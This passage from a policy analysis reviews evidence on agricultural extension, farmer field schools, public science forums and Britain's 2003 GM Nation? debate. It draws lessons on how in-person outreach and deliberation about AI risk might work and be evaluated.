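Between 10 and 15 million farmers in 90 countries have attended a field school. Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues (2014) collected 92 evaluations for *Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes* and judged only 15 sound enough to guide policy. None of the 92 used random assignment, and the weaker studies tended to report larger effects.

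In the better studies, farmers who had attended the schools scored 0.21 of a standard deviation higher on knowledge tests than similar farmers who had not. That would move an average farmer from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Their use of recommended practices was 0.22 of a standard deviation higher. Each figure comes from three studies. Yields were 13% higher across 11 studies, though Waddington and colleagues suspect that some disappointing results were never published. The schools were invented to reduce pesticide use, and the review gives two estimates of that reduction. One is 23%, from eight studies. The other is 17%, from nine studies, with a margin of error that includes no effect.

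A gain of 0.21 is modest for a season of weekly meetings, and it should lower expectations of what people can learn in one evening at a library.

Waddington and colleagues also found no improvement in knowledge, pesticide use or yields among the neighbours of farmers who attended. Where governments had expanded the schools nationwide, the review found no lasting benefits when researchers checked more than two years later. Part of the problem was that national programmes recruited facilitators from among existing agents, who were used to telling farmers what to do. Several studies found them lecturing in field schools as well. The review recommends choosing facilitators for their communication skills rather than their education.

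### Which farmers persuade their neighbours

When agents are scarce, it matters a great deal which local people they train. BenYishay and Mobarak (2014, *Social Learning and Communication*) tested this in 168 villages in Malawi, where more than half of the agents' posts were vacant and each agent covered about 2,450 households. The government wanted farmers to try a composting method and pit planting, which means sowing maize in small pits instead of along ridges. Only about 12% of farmers had heard of pit planting.

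BenYishay and Mobarak randomly assigned villages to different teachers. In some, the agent taught the farmers directly. In others, he trained either one "lead farmer", a literate early adopter whom the village saw as a leader, or five "peer farmers", whom the village saw as ordinary. Another 48 villages got no teaching. In half of the villages with each kind of teacher, the teachers could earn a reward worth about $80 per village if farmers learned the methods in the first year and used them in the second. The reward was a bicycle for agents, a bag of fertiliser for lead farmers and seed for peer farmers.

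The results come from *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi* by J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarises randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. For villages where the teachers could earn a reward, the table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of farmers using each method, compared with villages without teaching.

| Who taught | Pit planting | Composting |
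|---|---|---|
| Five peer farmers | +14 | +39 |
| One lead farmer | +7 | +28 |
| The agent alone | 0 | +13 |

Without a reward, all three kinds of teacher had less effect. Peer farmers in particular didn't learn the methods properly themselves, and only 39% held even one demonstration or training session, compared with 81% of those who could earn the seed. Models of social learning had usually assumed that farmers pick up new methods by watching their neighbours, without anyone making an effort to teach them. In Malawi, spreading the methods took effort, and peer farmers made much less of it without a reward.

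The peer farmers persuaded more people than the lead farmers did, even though before the experiment villagers had rated the lead farmers as more trustworthy and talked with them more often. The most persuasive peer farmers were those whose farms and inputs were most like their listeners', which suggests to BenYishay and Mobarak that farmers wanted to know whether a method would work on land like theirs. Peer farmers also did better in villages where the number of teachers per household was the same, so their advantage probably didn't come just from having five teachers instead of one.

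Other trials confirm that advice doesn't spread by itself. J-PAL's *Improving agricultural information and extension services to increase small-scale farmer productivity* (2023) reviews 41 of them. In western Kenya, farmers who ran a fertiliser test plot on their own land became much more likely to keep using fertiliser, but their neighbours did not. Neighbours took it up only when the farmer had invited them to watch the planting, fertilising and harvesting, and then they used it as much as the farmer did. In Mozambique, Florence Kondylis, Valerie Mueller and Jessica Zhu gave contact farmers direct training in place of the usual training-and-visit system. The contact farmers adopted the new techniques, but few other farmers followed them.

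People seem more likely to learn about and adopt a practice when they know several people trained in it. In another Malawian experiment in J-PAL's review, farmers with ties to more than one contact farmer were 33% more likely to have heard of pit planting than farmers with ties to none, and 90% more likely to use it. People may need to hear of a practice only once, but want a second source to confirm it before they try it.

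### Does the teacher have to be there?

Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach argued in 2019 that phones could do much of an extension agent's work at almost no cost. The evidence since then is good enough to compare phones with agents. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) reports six randomised experiments with 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda, some of whom received text messages recommending lime or fertiliser. The messages raised the share of farmers who followed the advice, measured by what they bought, by 2 percentage points from a low base. The effect on knowledge was larger, as the odds that a farmer could correctly say what lime is for rose by about half.

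A separate study in western Kenya had tested field days, where farmers gathered at test plots to see lime and other inputs in use. The field days raised lime use by 3.8 percentage points, nearly twice as much as the texts. But a field day cost about $9 per person who came, while three texts cost at most 3 cents. Even counting only a fifth of the field day's cost toward the lime lesson, Fabregas and colleagues estimated that getting one more farmer to try lime cost $38 to $46 in person and about $1.50 by text. They could not compare how long the two effects lasted.

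One of the six experiments added a phone call from a field officer, who repeated the advice and answered questions. The call made farmers more aware of lime but no more likely to buy it. When the researchers offered a call instead of making one, only 13% of farmers asked for it. More detailed messages about local soil also raised knowledge without raising purchases. The effect of the texts wore off after a season unless the senders repeated them, so the texts probably worked partly as reminders.

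Other evidence on phones is consistent with this. The 2019 review by Fabregas and colleagues combined eight estimates of the effect of digital advice on harvests, four from phone-only services and four from services that included a visit or another in-person element. Harvests rose by about 4% on average, and the services with an in-person element did not produce larger gains. In India, 1,200 cotton farmers in 40 villages took part in a trial of advice by recorded voice message, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone-Based Extension Services and Agricultural Advice for Cotton Farmers in Gujarat*. In *'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice*, Cole and Fernando (2021) found that the farmers came to rely on different sources of information and used the recommended inputs, but that yields and profits did not consistently increase.

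Phone messages work less well when the advice is unfamiliar. In another Indian trial in J-PAL's review, texting farmers about a new flood-tolerant rice increased neither their knowledge nor their use of it. Giving seed dealers some of the seed and information to pass on to customers raised use by 56%. Lime is a simple product with a simple instruction. An argument about why people might lose control of advanced AI is much harder to follow than advice about rice, so the case for a teacher who can answer questions is stronger for AI risk than the Kenyan texts suggest.

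The cost is still a serious problem. Reaching 1% of American adults, about 2.7 million people, would cost about $24 million at Kenyan field-day prices, and American prices would be several times higher. If the events changed attendees' views by the same 3.8 points, national opinion would move by 0.04 of a point. Outreach on this scale can matter for the people who attend. It could also matter if they persuaded many others, but the trials above give little reason to expect that.

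### What a farmer can check and a citizen cannot

A farmer who doubts advice about lime can spread some lime on one strip and weigh the maize. Rain and luck make the result less certain, but he can repeat the test next year, and he loses very little if the lime fails. A citizen who hears that advanced AI might escape human control cannot run a similar test. She may find out that the claim is true only when it is too late, and one uneventful year would not show that it is false.

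Being able to check advice against their own accounts also protects farmers when the advice is bad. In Bali, seaweed farmers declined to follow a local organisation's planting recommendations because these would have raised the harvest but lowered their profits. Kenya's agriculture ministry recommended the amount of fertiliser that gave the biggest crop, which was well above the amount that paid best. J-PAL uses both cases to argue that advisers should pay attention to what farmers want. Someone on a library course about AI risk has no accounts to check the teaching against, so she has to judge whether the teacher is honest and whether other experts agree. Deliberation tries to solve this by letting her question experts who disagree with each other, which agricultural extension seldom does.

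Waddington and colleagues think the practices taught in farmer field schools failed to spread partly because other farmers needed to see the benefits for themselves, and the benefits of spraying less are hard to see. If neighbours don't copy a method that could save them money by the end of the season, a belief about the coming decades will probably spread even less readily this way.

People can miss what is in front of them, though, and a good teacher can point it out. The same Balinese farmers had grown seaweed for years without noticing that the size of the pieces they planted affected the crop. They changed the size after researchers ran trials and showed them the results. An educator can do something similar with current AI, for example by cloning a volunteer's voice or catching a chatbot inventing a legal case. People can check on the spot that AI does these things. They learn rather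 little from the demonstration about systems that do not exist yet, and may well draw too much from it in either direction, for example by dismissing all future AI because today's chatbot got a sum wrong.

The trials' findings on knowledge carry over to AI more easily than their findings on adoption, because a farmer can adopt lime by himself but a citizen cannot adopt a safety law alone. The reward that worked so well in Malawi would be indefensible here, because nobody should trust a librarian who is rewarded for making residents more or less afraid of AI.

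### Biotechnology on the farm and nanotechnology in the museum

Extension services faced these problems when universities began to develop GM crops. The clearest case is the Hawaiian papaya. A virus reached the state's main growing district in 1992 and had roughly halved production by 1998, when growers received seed for a GM papaya that resisted it. University researchers had already grown the new trees in the infected district, where anyone could compare them with the stunted trees nearby. Growers adopted the GM papaya quickly, and it became most of the state's crop.

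That did not settle the argument over GM crops among other residents. In 2013 the council of Hawaii County, where most of the papayas grow, banned new GM crops in open fields but exempted papaya. A federal court later struck the ban down. The test plots had shown growers what they wanted to know, that the trees survived, but offered no relevant evidence to people who worried about long-term health effects or seed companies' power.

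The universities also had a stake in the technology they were teaching about. Their extension staff explained food biotechnology to consumers while colleagues at the same universities were developing it. An organiser with such a stake can easily count a more favourable attitude as a successful lesson. Because knowledge and approval are only weakly linked, as described above, an evaluation should report them separately.

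The museum forums on nanotechnology did this fairly well. The Nanoscale Informal Science Education Network, a federally funded group of American science museums and universities, designed evening events that lasted two to two and a half hours. The one on health care opened with about an hour of talks, in which one speaker explained the science and another its social and ethical implications. After questions, people sat at tables for 45 minutes and discussed nanoparticles in sunscreen, nanoparticles in cancer diagnosis, and under what conditions companies should be allowed to sell such products. Each table then reported its conclusions to the room.

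Flagg and Knight-Williams (2008), in *Summative Evaluation of NISE Network's Public Forum*, surveyed audiences at three museums, in San Francisco, Portland and Minnesota, just before and just after the forums. Respondents gave ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that nanotechnology works below the scale of ordinary microscopes | 34% | 69% |
| Would tell family and friends about its benefits | 50% | 63% |
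| Would tell family and friends about its risks | 13% | 69% |
| "I feel informed about nanotechnology" | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| "I can support my viewpoints" on its risks and benefits | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| How risky it is for American society | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| How beneficial it is for American society | 5.7 | 6.0 |

People outside science and medicine learned the most. Beforehand, only 13% of them had the scale right, compared with 56% of those who worked in science or medicine. Afterwards, 69% of each group did. People came in thinking mainly of benefits. They left rating the benefits slightly higher and the risks a full point higher, though they still thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

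These figures come from 32 people. Of the 78 who registered, 45 turned up, and 13 of those were under age or missed one of the surveys. Half of the 32 worked in science or medicine, and 56% had studied beyond a college degree. They also initially rated nanotechnology as less risky and more beneficial than the average American did. There was no control group. This hardly matters for the quiz question, because people are unlikely to learn the size of a nanometre by chance during a two-hour evening event. It matters more for the ratings because, as Flagg and Knight-Williams point out, filling in the first survey may have influenced what people listened for.

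The evaluation can't separate the effects of the talks from those of the discussion, and the participants may have been too similar to disagree much. One wrote that the table largely agreed and so might not have worked through the issues as hard as it could have. Only one museum gave each table a facilitator, and at the other two, some people fell silent as the evening went on. Two weeks later, about a quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey, or about four people, rated the small groups poorly. All of them had been at a museum without facilitators. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Rowe and Frewer's reasons for wanting a facilitator.

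Flagg and Knight-Williams also report a "multiplier effect", because 71% of follow-up respondents had since talked to others about the benefits of nanotechnology and 65% about the risks. Only 17 people responded, so 71% is 12 people, or about a quarter of the 45 who attended if nobody else talked about the benefits. Nobody asked the friends and relatives what they thought, and the farming trials show that such conversations can have little effect.

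The University of South Carolina offered more repeated contact through its Citizens' School of Nanotechnology, which began in 2004. Residents attended a series of evening sessions in which they read background material, heard researchers speak and questioned them. Unlike a single museum evening, this format gives people time to come back with another question. Most of the available information comes from the organisers' descriptions, which are more useful for planning such a course than for judging how much it changed participants' minds. The American forum of 2008 described above, which also lasted several weeks, did test its participants at the start and end.

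### In-person outreach about AI

Several countries now have programmes that resemble parts of this approach. In France, the national digital council supports Café IA, a network of informal sessions where people try AI tools and talk about them. Anyone can host a session, including libraries, associations and companies. In the Netherlands, the AI Parade has taken exhibitions and conversations about AI to public libraries. American extension services, which already have offices and trusted staff in rural counties, teach farmers, small businesses and older residents to use AI. AI safety groups run introductory workshops and reading groups, many of them at universities.

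Organisers of programmes like these usually report how many sessions they held and how many people came. Those figures show that people will give up an evening to talk about AI, but not what anyone learned, or whether anyone left more worried, less worried or with a different view of regulation. There appears to be no controlled trial of in-person AI outreach in which people answered the same questions before and after. The nearest evidence comes from the 32 people in the museums and from the farming trials, with the reservations above.

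A touring programme could also use the randomised comparison of towns proposed above for advertising campaigns. The AI Parade, for example, can't visit every library at once, so its organisers could randomise the order of visits. They could then survey library users in towns already visited and towns still waiting, including users who hadn't attended an event.

The sessions vary so much in content that they may even have opposite effects. A county agent who shows a farmer how to draft a grant application with a chatbot gives him a useful tool and probably, as noted above, a better opinion of it. If the farmer becomes less worried about AI in general, he may have learned something true about chatbots but nothing about the systems that worry researchers most. It would be a mistake to group his session with an AI safety workshop as "AI literacy" and look for a single effect.

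The reading groups that AI safety organisations run are the closest thing to a farmer field school on AI risk. A small group typically meets weekly for a month or two, reads arguments about advanced AI and discusses them with a facilitator. But the members tend to be students who are already interested in the subject, and some want to work on it. The people who choose the readings also generally think the danger is serious. A survey at the last meeting would suffer from both the self-selection and the drop-out described above.

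## The British GM crops debate of 2003 and other national debates

Reading groups on AI safety mostly reach people who already care about the subject. A government that wants to hear from everyone can instead hold meetings open to anyone. Britain did this in the summer of 2003 with GM Nation?, a six-week public debate on whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially, and thousands of people took part. Independent researchers followed the debate and then compared participants' views with those of a representative sample of the public. That makes it one of the best tests of who comes to an open public debate and how far organisers can treat participants' views as public opinion.

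### Why the government called a debate

British shoppers bought the first GM foods, a tomato paste and a cheese, without much fuss in the mid-1990s. Attitudes soured at the end of the decade, when North American soya arrived with GM and conventional beans mixed together, and scientists argued in public over whether GM potatoes were safe. Consumers had also just been through the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", in which ministers assured them that British beef was safe and then admitted in 1996 that it had probably killed people. When the government started large field trials of GM crops, protesters pulled up the plants.

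In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, a government advisory body with members from all sides of the argument, recommended a wide public debate before ministers decided what to do about the crops in the trials. Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, agreed in July 2002 and promised to listen to the public. She also ordered reviews of the science and the economics, to run alongside the debate. An independent Steering Board, drawn mostly from the commission, ran the debate. Its chair, Malcolm Grant, told the Open University that conventional consultations tended to consist of instructing people and half-listening to them, and that the Board wanted something quite different.

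The organisers' aims did not fit together well. Ministers wanted to find out what questions ordinary people had about GM, answer them with evidence, and let people debate and reach their own judgement. The Board also promised to tell the government about the nature and range of the public's views. An open meeting can serve the ministers' aims, but it can't establish what the wider public thinks, because nobody knows how the people who come differ from those who stay at home. Rowe and colleagues, whom the Board accepted as official evaluators, had to press it for a written list of objectives, which they received only after the first preparatory workshop. Several of the objectives, such as being "innovative", were impossible to measure.

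The debate was also short of money and time. Hagan reports in *Public debate or PR stunt?* that eleven scientific advisers called the original budget of £250,000 "derisory" and warned that the debate could look like a public relations exercise. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the budget later rose to £500,000, which many observers still thought too small.

### Six weeks of meetings

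In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them with members of the public who were not involved in the GM argument. The issues people raised there determined the topics of the debate's information booklet and of the 13 multiple-choice questions on its feedback form. This was one of the better features of the design, because officials or campaigners would probably have chosen narrower questions.

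The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. About 1,000 people came to six national meetings, and councils and other large organisations hosted about 40 regional ones. Local groups planned more than 600 others, though some may not have taken place. The organisers estimated total attendance at 20,000, but the feedback forms suggest this may be too high. The evaluators counted 36,553 returned forms, and 23% of the people who returned them had been to a meeting, which makes about 8,400 people. Others may have attended without filling in a form.

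The national meetings gave people little chance to weigh evidence. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises*, describe the usual routine. A video played while people found their seats and picked up a booklet with arguments on both sides, which they had no time to read. The organisers split them into small groups, and each group chose a moderator from its members and talked about whatever it liked. The moderators then summarised the discussions to the whole room, and everyone filled in the form.

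Participants enjoyed these events and generally thought the organisers ran them fairly and competently. But the meetings had no session for questioning experts, no trained facilitator at each table and no requirement to consider the other side. The magazine spiked's hostile account of one launch meeting, *modified discussion* (2003), complains that the company representatives mostly listened or agreed with each other, and that most people there had wanted to hear experts from both sides.

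The local meetings varied far more, and people who went to them disagreed about what they were like. CropGen, an industry-funded group, said that openly anti-GM organisations had arranged and chaired many of them. The Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, said its speakers had been invited to nearly 50 and found audiences determined to hear every point of view. The evaluators saw only a handful, but noticed that at one stage the most up-to-date list of local meetings was on the website of a GM pressure group, so people who followed the campaign against GM were most likely to know where to go.

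### What the forms showed and what the public thought

The answers on the forms were mostly hostile to GM crops. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), from a group that campaigns against GM, reprints the Board's analysis. Of the people who explained in their own words when they would accept GM crops in Britain, 54% said never. Another 18% would accept them only if they could not contaminate other crops, 13% wanted more research first, and 2% would accept them unconditionally. These percentages come from a random sample of 2,045 forms, because the Board did not classify every written answer.

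Some journalists treated the results as a measure of national opinion. McCarthy, in a report in the *New Zealand Herald*, called the exercise an "unprecedented test of public opinion" that had revealed deep hostility across the population. The *Daily Mail* said that nine out of ten had voted no.

The evaluators had commissioned a survey to check. The polling company MORI, now Ipsos, interviewed 1,363 people in their homes across England, Scotland and Wales between 19 July and 12 September 2003. In Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The 18-point gap between 54% and 36% is a poor measure of how unrepresentative the debate was, though it is the one usually given. The two questions differ, because people can oppose GM food without wanting to ban GM crops for ever. Opposition in MORI's polls also varied during the year, from 56% in February to 46% in June,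 and using the February figure would leave a gap of only two points.

A better comparison uses statements that appeared, in nearly the same words, on both the form and the survey.

| Agreed that... | Feedback forms | MORI survey |
|---|---|---|
| We don't know enough about GM food's long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit people in developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could help provide cheaper food in Britain | 14% | 45% |
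| GM crops could help the environment by needing fewer chemicals | 14% | 44% |
| They would be happy to eat GM food | 8% | 28% |

People who filled in the forms were only a little more worried about health than the public was. The two groups differed much more over benefits, which most of those who filled in the forms rejected and many other people accepted. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, conclude that British opinion was fragmented, with a lot of ambivalence as well as outright opposition. In the survey, 56% said they had mixed feelings about GM food. People with mixed feelings have little reason to attend a public meeting, and they contributed rather little to the debate.

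The last row of the table gives a rough estimate of how strong the self-selection was. Of the people who filled in the forms, 86% were unhappy about eating GM food and 8% were happy, compared with 46% and 28% in the survey.

(86 ÷ 8) ÷ (46 ÷ 28) ≈ 6.5

If taking part did not change people's answers, people unhappy about eating GM food were six or seven times as likely to send in a form as people happy about it. Fewer than one British adult in 1,000 sent one, so a small, motivated minority could easily dominate the totals.

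Giving more weight to underrepresented age groups and regions, a common correction for unrepresentative samples, would have removed little of the bias here. People aged 35 to 64 returned 60% of the forms but made up 39% of the population, and the South West returned 22% of the forms with 8% of the population. But even women and the middle-aged, the two most hostile groups, were only about 4 percentage points more likely than average to say "never". Respondents' attitudes were unrepresentative in every age group and region.

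*UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003), a *New Scientist* report, says that groups opposed to GM crops, including the National Federation of Women's Institutes, urged their members to attend. Observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour. According to GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*, the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represented companies such as Monsanto, claimed that a statistical grouping of the answers showed campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, and Grant rejected the accusation.

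The industry's figure was probably the sum of two groups in the Board's analysis, the 47% it classed as implacably opposed to GM and the 32% as somewhat opposed. The Board grouped people by how similar their answers were, which can't show whether a response was orchestrated or sincere. It also looked for copied text in 200 written answers and found three people who had reproduced the same list of questions. This rules out a crude letter-writing campaign, but not ordinary mobilisation, in which an organisation tells its members about a meeting and they go and say what they think.

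The debate also largely failed to reach the rest of the country. In the MORI interviews, which began the day after the debate ended, 71% of people had never heard of it.

### The narrow-but-deep groups

The Board knew that volunteers might not represent the wider public, so it paid for a second exercise. Recruiters chose 77 people as a cross-section of the population, leaving out anyone who already knew much about the GM debate or was heavily involved in it, and divided them into ten groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, members read the official material and anything else they could find, and kept diaries of newspaper cuttings, conversations and thoughts. The Board called these groups "narrow but deep" because they included few people but engaged them for longer than a public meeting could.

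Members answered the same 13 questions as everyone else, once at the start of the first meeting and again at the start of the second. The timing matters, because any change reflects the first discussion and two weeks of private reading, but not the second discussion. The Board described these movements:

| Subject | Change over the two weeks |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits from non-food GM crops | More willing to accept them |
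| Benefits for developing countries | Slightly more willing to accept them |
| Other claimed benefits | More doubtful |
| The commonly cited risks | More worried about all of them |
| Long-term effects on human health | More convinced that nobody knows enough |

The members started with less definite views than the people at the open meetings. Many said they knew little about GM and felt unable to give an opinion on some points. By the second meeting they had firmer views on both sides of the question, but their worries had grown more than their hopes. They wanted the government to wait for more tests, firm regulation and proof that society would benefit, rather than reject GM crops outright, whereas just over half of those who filled in the forms wanted no GM crops ever.

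With only 77 people, moderate changes could be due to chance. Suppose 20 had become more worried on some question and 10 less worried. The net change would be 13 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The real uncertainty is larger, because people in the same group influenced one another. Answers to 13 questions mostly moved towards worry, which is somewhat better evidence than any single result, but the answers are related, so they aren't 13 separate confirmations.

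There was also no control group, and heavy press coverage of GM that summer might have made participants more concerned regardless of the discussions. MORI's national polls are a rough substitute. Opposition to GM food in those polls fell between February and September, so the news was apparently not turning the country against GM while the groups became more concerned. However, the polls asked a different question from the one put to the groups, and the last poll was part of a much longer questionnaire, which may account for some of the drop.

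Members also chose most of their reading themselves. Coghlan reports that most relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from people with a stake in the argument, without checking the originals. So they partly experienced an awareness campaign run by newspapers and pressure groups. The result can't show what the same 77 people would have concluded after questioning experts who disagreed with each other.

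### Did engagement harden attitudes?

The Board's report of September 2003 listed seven key messages. The most disputed message was that the more people engaged with GM, the more their attitudes hardened and their concerns intensified. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), a trade-press report, concluded that the findings would bring little comfort to anyone hoping for wider acceptance of GM food. The findings also contradicted the deficit model.

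The Board's claim combined two bodies of evidence that support different conclusions. One was the forms, on which active participants were more hostile to GM than people who had taken little part. That difference would appear if opponents were more likely to join in, whether or not joining in changed anyone's views. Nearly three-quarters of those who returned forms said the debate had not changed their views, and only 4% said it had changed them a lot. People with no fixed position on GM had taken the least part, yet were the most likely to have changed their minds. The Board itself thought this apparent paradox reflected the sort of person who follows politics closely and has already decided about GM, which is an explanation based on self-selection rather than on the debate hardening people's views.

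The meetings seem to have changed some people's views. Among people attending a GM meeting for the first time, 32% said their views had changed a little or a lot, compared with 19% of everyone who returned a form. But these figures don't show which way views moved, and people may misremember what they used to think.

The narrow-but-deep groups provided the only evidence that the same people's views hardened over time. The Board also used them as what it called a control on the open debate, arguing that they showed the general public was not a completely different audience from the activists. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend criticised this inference in a 2003 letter to *Nature*, "Flaws undermine results of UK biotech debate". According to the Open University, the organisers then played down the claim and stressed instead that the groups had let them follow people's views as they developed.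 This change was sensible, because people who share some worries with activists may still want a different policy, as the group members did.

Robin Grove-White, an academic who defended the exercise in the same journal, argued that critics should judge it as public deliberation rather than as research. That is fair to the people who attended, but harder to accept as a defence of the Board's report, which made general statements about what the British public thought. Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, asked more broadly how much legitimacy this kind of public consultation has. People who attend open meetings are neither elected nor selected to represent the population, so ministers can reasonably learn from their arguments without treating the majority view among them as the public's verdict.

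The evaluators took a position between the Board and its harshest critics. Their director, Nick Pidgeon, quoted in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), said the survey broadly confirmed several of the Board's conclusions, especially the widespread concern about risks and the wish for independent regulation, but that outright opposition was probably lower than many of the findings suggested. The evaluators' paper *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) attributes the debate's flaws partly to pressure of time, money and politics, and partly to the organisers' lack of expertise in designing such events. According to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*, the evaluators also called the production of the Board's report "over-hasty and under-resourced".

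The survey can't show whether attitudes hardened, because MORI interviewed people only once. On the available evidence, the format accounts for most of the hostility on the forms. Two weeks of reading and one discussion probably did make the 77 participants more cautious, though nobody can say by how much. Audiences at the museum forums on nanotechnology moved in a similar direction, so this may be common when people first look into a technology.

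### What happened to the crops

The trial results came out in October 2003, a few weeks after the Board's report. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, which was bad for wildlife, while GM maize fields had more. In March 2004 Beckett announced that the government would oppose growing the beet and the rape the way farmers had managed them in the trials. She approved in principle one variety of GM maize for cattle feed, on conditions that included further monitoring and a time limit on the consent.

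The decision on each crop followed its trial results. Ministers approved the maize even though the Board had reported little support for early commercialisation of any GM crop. Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only a minor influence and no clear input into the policy that followed. That seems right, although the conditions addressed worries that people had raised, and ministers might have set looser conditions without six weeks of bad publicity.

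Opponents also disputed the science behind the maize decision. Farmers had sprayed most of the conventional maize in the trials with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the European Union was about to ban, so the comparison was biased toward the GM crop. A paper in *Nature* calculated that GM maize would still be better for wildlife than conventional maize grown without atrazine. *Bogus Comparison in GM Maize Trial* (Saunders and Ho, 2004), from a group critical of GM, called that calculation highly misleading.

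Three weeks after Beckett's announcement, Bayer CropScience, which owned the maize, gave it up. The company said that the conditions and delays would make an already ageing variety uneconomic. British farmers grew no GM crops commercially in the following years. No British law had banned the crops, although *A Critical Discourse Analysis of the 'GM Nation?' public debate* (Attar, 2012) describes the period as a moratorium. British supermarkets had already refused to stock GM food, so companies had little reason to pursue a market that hardly existed. Campaigners had helped to persuade the supermarkets years earlier, so public opposition probably did more to keep GM crops out of Britain through its influence on supermarkets than through the debate.

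In the MORI survey, 59% agreed that the debate would make no difference because the government had already made up its mind. The evaluators thought that ministers' statements at the time might have encouraged this cynicism. Yet when MORI described GM Nation? to respondents, 77% thought that similar debates would be useful for other new developments in science and technology (Pidgeon 2004, *Perceptions and Public Policy*). The South Korean government, whose deliberation on nuclear power is described below, responded to the same suspicion by promising in advance to respect the outcome.

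### Denmark, the Netherlands and France

Denmark relied on small panels instead of open meetings. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had created to encourage discussion of new technologies, ran consensus conferences on subjects including gene technology, food irradiation and, in 1999, GM food. For each conference it picked about 15 volunteers who differed in age, education, work and home region. They spent two weekends reading background material and choosing questions, and then questioned experts in public. The panel wrote its own report. Experts could correct factual errors but had no say over the conclusions.

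Parliament acted on some of these reports, making decisions similar to what the panels had recommended. After the first conference, it left gene technology in animals out of a national biotechnology research programme, and after the conference on irradiation, it allowed the treatment only for dried spices. But Danish politicians were already cautious, having passed one of the world's first laws on gene technology in 1986, so many of them already wanted the restraint that a panel might urge. These conferences are better evidence of how a mini-public can contribute to lawmaking than of how it changes minds, because the recorded results are recommendations and laws rather than surveys of the panel before and after.

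The Dutch government held a public debate called Food and Genes in 2001, two years before the British one. A committee led by a former minister, Jan Terlouw, ran public meetings and paid local organisations to arrange their own discussions. Partway through, a coalition of campaign groups that included Greenpeace walked out, complaining that the organisers' information was one-sided and that the debate assumed GM food would arrive. The committee reported that the Dutch would accept GM food on conditions such as safety and labelling that let shoppers choose.

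Many campaigners against GM took part in the British debate, which ended in strong opposition to GM crops. The Dutch debate ended in conditional acceptance after campaigners left. Dutch opinion may have been milder to begin with, so attendance may not explain the whole difference. But a campaign group can change the result of an open debate by deciding whether to take part, which it could not do with a panel that someone else had selected.

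British scientists and officials concluded that they had consulted the public about GM too late, after people had formed firm positions. They began to recommend what Pidgeon's 2004 talk calls "upstream" engagement, meaning public discussion well before a technology is widely used or disputed. Nanotechnology was the obvious candidate, since only 19% of people in a January 2004 British survey could offer any definition of it. This change in thinking led to NanoJury UK, a citizens' jury covered in the next section.

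France tried to hold an early national debate on nanotechnology. Its public debate commission, an independent body that more often handles disputes over motorways and power lines, held meetings in cities across the country from October 2009 to February 2010. Protesters shouted down speakers and prevented the meeting in Grenoble, a centre of nanotechnology research. The organisers cancelled some later meetings and restricted attendance at others or moved them online.

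The protesters argued that the government had already committed large sums to nanotechnology, so the debate could only make people feel they had agreed to it. Levidow (2022) makes a similar complaint about state-sponsored exercises on GM crops across Europe. He argues that some participants tried to discuss other futures for farming, but the organisers turned their questions into regulatory ones and protected the technology itself from challenge. The complaint only partly fits Britain, because anyone could say "never" on the form and most respondents did. It fits the French case better, and it suggests that holding a debate early does not prevent this problem if the important decisions have already been made.

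The meetings in France produced no data on whether people changed their minds, and the disruption drove away people who had come to listen. The main policy to follow was a compulsory register of nanomaterials that companies make, import or distribute in France. It took effect in 2013, but parliament had committed to it in a law passed in August 2009, two months before the first meeting.

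## Small-group deliberation on nanotechnology

Upstream engagement is meant to avoid a problem seen in the British GM debate, where most people who came to the meetings had already made up their minds. Its supporters often cite a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a government can easily control a technology but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

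Most Americans, like most Britons, were unfamiliar with nanotechnology. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) surveyed Americans in December 2006 and found that 53% had heard nothing about it and another 28% just a little (*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*). The law behind the American research programme also stressed public input, according to *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008).

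Advanced AI today resembles nanotechnology in the 2000s in some respects. Enthusiasts then made large claims about machines nobody had built, other experts disputed them, and governments were already spending heavily on research. But Americans know far more about today's AI than they knew about nanotechnology then, and about half are more concerned than excited about AI. Nanotechnology is therefore a better comparison for the risks of future AI systems than for chatbots. People's answers about those future risks still depend heavily on how pollsters word the question, which suggests that many opinions have yet to settle.

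Asking early has a drawback, though. People who have heard nothing about a technology depend on whatever the organisers give them to read.

### A month of discussion in six places

The most ambitious American attempt was the National Citizens' Technology Forum, the month-long conference on human enhancement described above. Universities in Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, New Hampshire and Wisconsin each hosted a group, because the country was too large for a Danish-style conference at a single site. The groups discussed enhancements such as implants that link a brain to a computer.

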